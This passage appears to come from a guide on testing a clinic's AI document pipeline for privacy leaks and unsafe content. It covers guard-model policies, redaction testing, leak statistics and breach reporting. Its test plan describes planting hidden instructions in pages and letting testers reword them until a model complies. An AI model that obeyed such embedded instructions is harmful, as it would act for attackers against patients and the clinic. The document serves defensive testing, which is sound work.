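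Two guards can also disagree about a textbook diagram of the human body because their policies differ. OpenAI's definition of sexual content excludes sex education and wellness. Llama Guard 4's default description covers depictions of nude adults and makes no exception for textbooks. Its default policy also forbids an AI system from giving specialized medical advice or revealing sensitive information about private individuals, so the guard could flag a good summary of a patient's letter written for the patient's own doctor. A clinic should rewrite those categories before turning the guard on.

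Written exceptions help, but people can exploit them. If the policy allows slurs in news reports, someone can put a fake headline above an insult. The guard also can't use context it isn't given. A reply such as "look who's back" can be friendly or threatening depending on what came before, but Majumdar and colleagues judged each Bluesky post without the conversation around it or the pages it linked to.

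### Blocking, reviewing, warning and restricting by age

OpenAI tells developers to use moderation scores as signals for their own policy rather than block content automatically. It adds that a model's refusal may trigger a flag because it mentions the harmful subject, so automatic blocking could hide an answer that tells a user where to find help.

| Response | Who pays if the content was harmless | Who pays if the content was harmful |
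|---|---|---|
| Blocking | The author, and readers who needed the information | Almost nobody, if the block comes before anyone sees it |
| Human review | The author, who waits, and anyone whose private picture a stranger examines | The reviewer, who has to look at it |
| Warning | Readers, who have an extra click, and the author, who may lose some of them | People who click, and the person the content attacks |
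| Age restriction | Teenagers who need it for school, and adults who must prove their age | Adults who see it, and the person it attacks |

A warning suits the newspaper page because readers can decide whether to look. It does little for a classmate humiliated by a meme, since other people can still see the meme. Age restriction has the same weakness and makes more sense for pornography, where the main aim is to keep children from seeing it.

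The rooftop post needs none of these four. Blocking it would stop the writer from asking for help, and a bare refusal might do the same. *Compositional Unalignment* pairs such questions in its training examples with a helpful reply that recognizes the risk. If the guard is wrong and the writer was thinking of a skydive, a kind question would do very little harm.

Human review works only if the model flags few enough posts. If a social network had people review every post that Shieldstral flagged, a million random posts would require about 342,000 reviews, or 5,700 hours of work at a minute each. Reviewers also don't always agree. Majumdar and colleagues found strong agreement between the people who labeled their posts, but when two of them examined posts on which two models disagreed, their agreement about the better decision was only fair. For posts that one model classified as rude and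 the other as safe, they preferred the same decision just 40% of the time. A second reviewer and an appeal would therefore help most in borderline cases.

Sexual images of children need a separate procedure. OpenAI tells developers never to submit known or suspected material like this to its general moderation model, and offers a separate classifier to approved organizations. A reviewer shouldn't forward such an image to colleagues for a second opinion or test it on other services.

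### The privacy cost of checking every image

To find the few harmful pictures, a service has to check all the harmless ones, including family photographs, bank letters and medical scans. If another company runs the moderation service, it receives a copy of each picture. A clinic that redacts a page before sending it to its AI provider gains little if it has already sent the original to a moderation service.

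Wrongful flags also intrude on privacy when people review them. At the rates that *PGuard* reports, a million harmless requests would produce between 1,100 and 6,000 flags, and a stranger might then open each flagged picture. This would most affect people whose innocent images resemble forbidden ones, such as a parent who photographs a child's rash for a doctor.

Running the guard on the user's device avoids sending the picture anywhere. Singh and colleagues chose a model with 4 billion parameters partly so that it could run where computing power is limited. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes about 8 GB of memory, which is too much for many phones. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would reduce this to about 2 GB. Singh and colleagues found that Nemotron took 76 milliseconds to check an image with text, compared with 118 for Llama Guard 4, but they ran the test on an NVIDIA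 H100, a data-center chip. They didn't test how fast or accurate a compressed version would be on a phone.

Checking images on a device protects privacy only if the results stay there too, as when a phone blurs a violent picture without reporting it. If the phone reports every match to a company, an error can expose a private photograph or start an investigation.

Checking on the device is also a poor way to enforce rules against its owner, who may be able to switch off the check or test altered pictures until one passes. Local checking is better suited to warnings that the user wants, or to a parent's settings on a child's phone. A public platform would still need to check the pictures people choose to publish on its servers, but this intrudes less on privacy because the author means others to see them.

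The clinic can run a small guard model on its own computer to check the original pages before redaction, without giving an outsider a copy. If the clinic prefers a hosted service, it should send only the redacted pages. The service couldn't check anything harmful under a solid box, but the main model wouldn't receive it either.

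## Testing the whole process before and after release

A clinic's pipeline can leak a patient's policy number even when each part works correctly. For example, if the redaction tool paints over the number in the page image but the next program attaches the original file's text layer, the AI service still receives the number. To find such faults, the clinic has to run pages with known contents through the whole pipeline and examine what reaches the service.

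### Building the test set

The test set should cross what the pipeline has to catch with the places where it can appear:

| | Text layer | Scan | Chart | Photograph | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Under a black box | In a handwritten note | On an axis label | On a staff badge | In a browser tab |
| Chart value | In alternative text | In a scanned report | As an unlabeled bar | On a monitor in the room | In an open dashboard |
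| Instruction | White on white | In pale gray print | In the caption | On a wall sign | In a pop-up |
| Disallowed message | In a comment | In a threatening letter | In a hateful label | In graffiti | In a chat window |

Each of these 20 combinations needs clean and degraded versions. Four conditions (clean, low-resolution, rotated, and with a stamp over part of the content) bring the table to 80 cells. The clinic may skip cases it never expects to see but should list them as untested. Every carrier also needs harmless pages, such as a prescription that tells the patient to take a tablet.

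High overall recall can hide poor recall in a small category. *De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)* describes software that found 92% to 100% of most kinds of identifier in written reports, but only 61% to 62% of the names of hospitals and early learning centers. Those two kinds made up 69 of the 12,910 items, so missing all of them would have lowered overall recall by only about half a percentage point. If a category has no test items, failures in it don't lower overall recall at all.

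Public benchmarks have the same weakness. *CC-OCR v2* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) labels 7,093 document-reading samples by ten factors, including lighting, layout and image quality. Clear images make up 91.5% of the samples, so the overall score mostly reflects performance on clear images. The paper therefore also reports scores for each condition, but omits a model's score for any condition with fewer than five valid samples.

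### Five measures that should stay separate

| Measure | What the clinic counts |
|---|---|
| Missed items | Private or harmful items that get through, as a share of all such items |
| Unsafe pages | Pages with at least one missed item, as a share of pages that had something to catch |
| Wrongful removal | Harmless words, values or pages that the pipeline removes or blocks |
| Successful harmful actions | Test instructions that the assistant carries out to the end |
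| Lost usefulness | Questions that the assistant can answer from the original page but not from the processed one |

The first two measures can differ widely, because 20 missed items may all be on one page or make 20 pages unsafe.

In *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*, 13 of the 71 reports that contained names still showed at least part of a name after redaction. Experts judged that one of the 13 exposed a direct identifier, two exposed an indirect identifier, and the other ten, some of which showed only initials, could not identify anyone. The clinic should also record how serious each miss is, although initials may be enough for a reader who already knows the patient.

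An item should count as missed when someone can still read it or work it out. *LeakageBench* scored the shape of the box instead, which made its main figure hard to interpret.

For *Development of an Open-Source Annotated Glaucoma Medication Dataset From Clinical Notes*, two eye doctors checked 480 notes that a program had redacted and found ten remaining identifiers, including seven names of private clinics and two dates with typing errors. The program had also removed an average of 6.3 words per note that identified no one, or about 3,000 in total. Losing a drug's dose could make a summary dangerous in a way that losing "the" would not, so the clinic needs to test the model's answers as well as count the removed words.

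A single combined score would hide these trade-offs. A pipeline that blacks out every page misses nothing, and a guard model can catch nearly everything by flagging far too much.

### What 300 clean pages can prove

Difficult cases make up a much larger share of the test set than of ordinary traffic, so the test set's error rate doesn't show how often real pages leak. The clinic can estimate that by having a person check a random sample of the pages the pipeline releases.

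Suppose the clinic checks 300 pages and finds no leaks. If the true share of leaking pages is *p*, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 1\%$$

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule of three as a shortcut, which divides 3 by the sample size and works for samples larger than 30. The University of York teaches a stricter version that uses 2.5% instead of 5% and would raise the bound to about 1.2%.

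If the clinic processes 20,000 pages a year, a leak rate of 1% means 200 pages with leaks a year. The clean sample doesn't rule that out. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the clinic would have to check about 3,000 pages and find no leaks.

The calculation also assumes that the checker notices every leak. If the checker notices only half of the leaking pages, the bound doubles to about 2%. A checker who looks only at the rendered page will never find text under a black box, however large the sample is.

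Rare kinds of page need their own samples. If 2% of the clinic's pages contain charts, a sample of 300 will include about six, and finding no leaks in those six is still compatible with a leak rate of up to 39% for charts. Pages from the same file tend to share faults, so 300 pages from 300 files are better evidence than 300 pages from ten.

If one of the 300 pages leaks, the bound rises to about 1.6%. After fixing the fault, the clinic needs a fresh sample, because rerunning the old pages mainly shows that the fix works on the page that prompted it.

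### Estimating what two reviewers missed

People can check redactions faster when they look only for what the software failed to redact. In *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records*, 14 reviewers each checked about 130 redacted nursing notes this way. There were 1,836 notes in total, so each note seems to have had only one reader, which leaves no way to estimate how much the readers missed.

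With two independent reviewers, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate. Suppose one finds 90 private items in a file, the other finds 80, and 72 items are on both lists. The second reviewer found 72 of the first one's 90 items, or 80%. If that reviewer finds 80% of everything, the 80 items are 80% of the total:

$$\text{estimated total}=\frac{90\times 80}{72}=100\qquad\qquad \text{found}=90+80-72=98$$

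Both reviewers therefore missed an estimated two items. The method is called capture-recapture because biologists first used it to count animals. El Emam and Laitenberger studied its use in software inspections, where the estimate helps a team decide whether to inspect a document again.

The estimate depends on the reviewers missing different things for unrelated reasons. Suppose the "reviewers" are two text-based tools, and the file also shows 50 salaries only as bar heights in a chart. Neither tool can find these salaries, so the counts remain 90, 80 and 72 and the estimated total remains 100. The true total is 150, so the tools have found 65% of it instead of 98%, and this error can't be detected from the three counts alone.

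A partial blind spot also makes the estimate too low. If half of 100 items are easy to find and half are hard, and two reviewers each find 95% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, the formula would give an average estimate of about four items missed by both, when the actual average is about 13.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam note that the method also underestimates the faults remaining in software, because real inspections don't fully meet its assumptions. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found no model accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. The clinic should treat "two left" as a probable minimum. It will also get a better estimate by pairing a text-based tool with a person who checks the page images, as long as neither has access to the other's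 marks.

### Planting items with known answers

The clinic can find a blind spot that both tools share by testing them on pages whose contents it knows. If it puts 20 invented salaries in charts and neither tool finds any, the problem is clear without a formula. The medical image challenge used a similar method, with invented identifiers added to real scans.

Planted items should resemble real ones. A clinic whose patients have names from many languages learns little from planting 20 copies of "John Smith", and invented policy numbers should follow the insurers' formats. Each item should be unique so that staff can search for it in the redacted file, the request to the AI service, the model's answer and the logs. To test for prompt injection, staff can plant an instruction to do something harmless, such as email the clinic's own test inbox, and count the messages that arrive.

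The clinic needs a list of the planted pages so that nobody pays a fake invoice. If the test set also includes real pages, its answer key lists every private detail on them in plain text and needs as much protection as the patients' records.

### Testers who know the defense

A fixed test set only measures how the pipeline handles known attacks. Someone who knows how the defense works can design a new attack to get past it, such as a pixel pattern that survives JPEG compression, or keep rewording an instruction until the model follows it.

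The clinic should therefore give a tester the detector's rules, the image settings and a fixed amount of time, and let the tester change an attack after each failure. The report should state the number of attempts and successes. The tests should run on a copy of the system that contains invented patient records and can't send anything outside.

For redaction, the tester receives the released file, the name of the redaction tool and a list of people whose names might be under the boxes. Suppose the clinic makes 20 test letters, each about one of its four doctors, chosen at random. A tester who guessed would name the right doctor in about five letters, and would get 12 or more right only about once in 1,000 tests. If the tester does get 12 or more right, the letters are leaking the names, perhaps through the width of the gaps.

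### Retesting after an update

An update can make a model better on average and much worse on the pages a clinic cares about. Peng and colleagues' results for two versions of Claude Opus, released three months apart, include these scores out of 100:

| Kind of document | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten kinds | 68.4 | 69.1 |
| Handwriting | 57.1 | 67.3 |
| Screens | 79.3 | 84.5 |
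| Medical | 58.8 | 37.6 |

These scores measure how well the models read and process documents, not how well they protect privacy. Both models also now have successors. The drop on medical pages might come from refusals or a changed output format rather than poorer reading. Either would be a problem for a clinic that used the model to find patients' names. The improvements can also cause problems, since a model that is better at handwriting may read a margin note the clinic had considered illegible.

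Changes in format can be especially damaging. Peng and colleagues describe models that found the right text but gave its coordinates on the wrong scale. Suppose a name starts 500 pixels from the left edge of a page 2,480 pixels wide, and the redaction software expects coordinates in thousandths of the page's width. If a new model version returns 500 in pixels, the software puts the box at pixel 1,240, halfway across the page. The name stays visible, and a log that only counts boxes won't show the error.

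The clinic should rerun the test set whenever it changes the model, prompt, OCR engine, resizing rule or file settings, and compare the results cell by cell before it switches. A hosted service may change its image processing without the clinic noticing, so a small automatic weekly test also makes sense. Some test pages should stay hidden from the people who tune the pipeline, because otherwise they may fix the errors on those pages and little else.

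### Review by someone who didn't make the redactions

A clerk who decided that a detail was harmless will probably decide the same on a second look. ICO's *How do we avoid an accidental breach when redacting information?* (2025) suggests that a colleague or senior member of staff review the redactions, or a sample of them. It also recommends recording who redacted what, when and why, and keeping clearly labeled copies of the original and redacted versions for as long as the organization needs them. Staff who propose redactions shouldn't cover the text completely, because a colleague might mistake the draft for the version to release.

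The reviewer can start with the released file alone and try to work out what is missing. Comparing it with the original afterward will show both sensitive items the clerk missed and harmless text the clerk removed. If the reviewer saw the original first, every gap would seem easy to fill.

Peng and colleagues used a similar process for the real business documents in their benchmark. They screened new documents for personal and confidential information, masked or replaced it in the image, and changed the answer key to match. They did this before anyone verified the answers or tested a model, so neither the image nor the key exposed the original information. Reviewers then inspected every redacted sample manually. The benchmark excludes samples if the remaining context still revealed the information or if redaction removed the evidence a question needed.

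The practice most worth copying is withholding a page that can't be both safe and useful. The procedure is still an incomplete model for a clinic, because Peng and colleagues don't report how many mistakes the inspection caught or whether anyone tried to recover the hidden text. They also kept the original release status of samples from older public datasets, so those samples didn't go through the screening applied to new documents.

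### What to do after a leak

If the clinic discovers that its pipeline has been sending patients' names to an outside accountant, it should first stop the uploads, take down any public copies and ask the accountant not to open or forward the files.

Before anyone deletes or repairs anything, the clinic should save the exact files that went out, the images the model received, the logs, the software versions and the list of recipients. Only investigators should have access to this material. They can then find out when the fault began and search everything the pipeline has released since, because a wrong setting rarely affects just one page.

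Next, the clinic sends corrected files and asks every recipient, including the AI provider, to delete the old ones and confirm that they have done so. After a public release, these requests may achieve little, as the volunteer archive of the Epstein files showed. The clinic should therefore assess the risk based on who may already have a copy.

British organizations must record every breach, even one they don't have to report, according to the ICO's *What is an accidental personal information breach?* (2025). If the breach is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, they must report it without undue delay and, where possible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. For the clinic, the 72 hours end at 4 p.m. on Monday. If the risk is high, the clinic must also tell the people affected without undue delay.

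Article 33 of the UK version of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), lists what the report to the regulator must contain:

- the nature of the breach, with the approximate number of people and records where possible
- a contact who can provide more information
- the likely consequences
- what the organization has done or plans to do about it

The clinic can send these details in stages, so it doesn't have to finish its investigation by Monday. If the clinic reports late, it must explain the delay. If an AI provider that processes files for the clinic discovers a breach first, it must notify the clinic without undue delay.

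The EU deadline is also 72 hours. The Council's negotiating position would extend it to 96, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), but the change isn't law. Inside Privacy's *EU Regulators Issue Opinion on Revisions of GDPR and Other Data Laws* reports that the EU's data protection authorities support both the longer deadline and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches. American clinics have to check the separate rules under HIPAA and state law.

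Finally, the clinic should recreate the failure with an invented patient and add it to the test set. If a name leaked from a rotated scan, the new tests should include rotated photographs and screenshots too. The clinic should restart the uploads only after the repaired pipeline passes the whole set, since a fix for rotated pages could easily move the boxes on straight ones.
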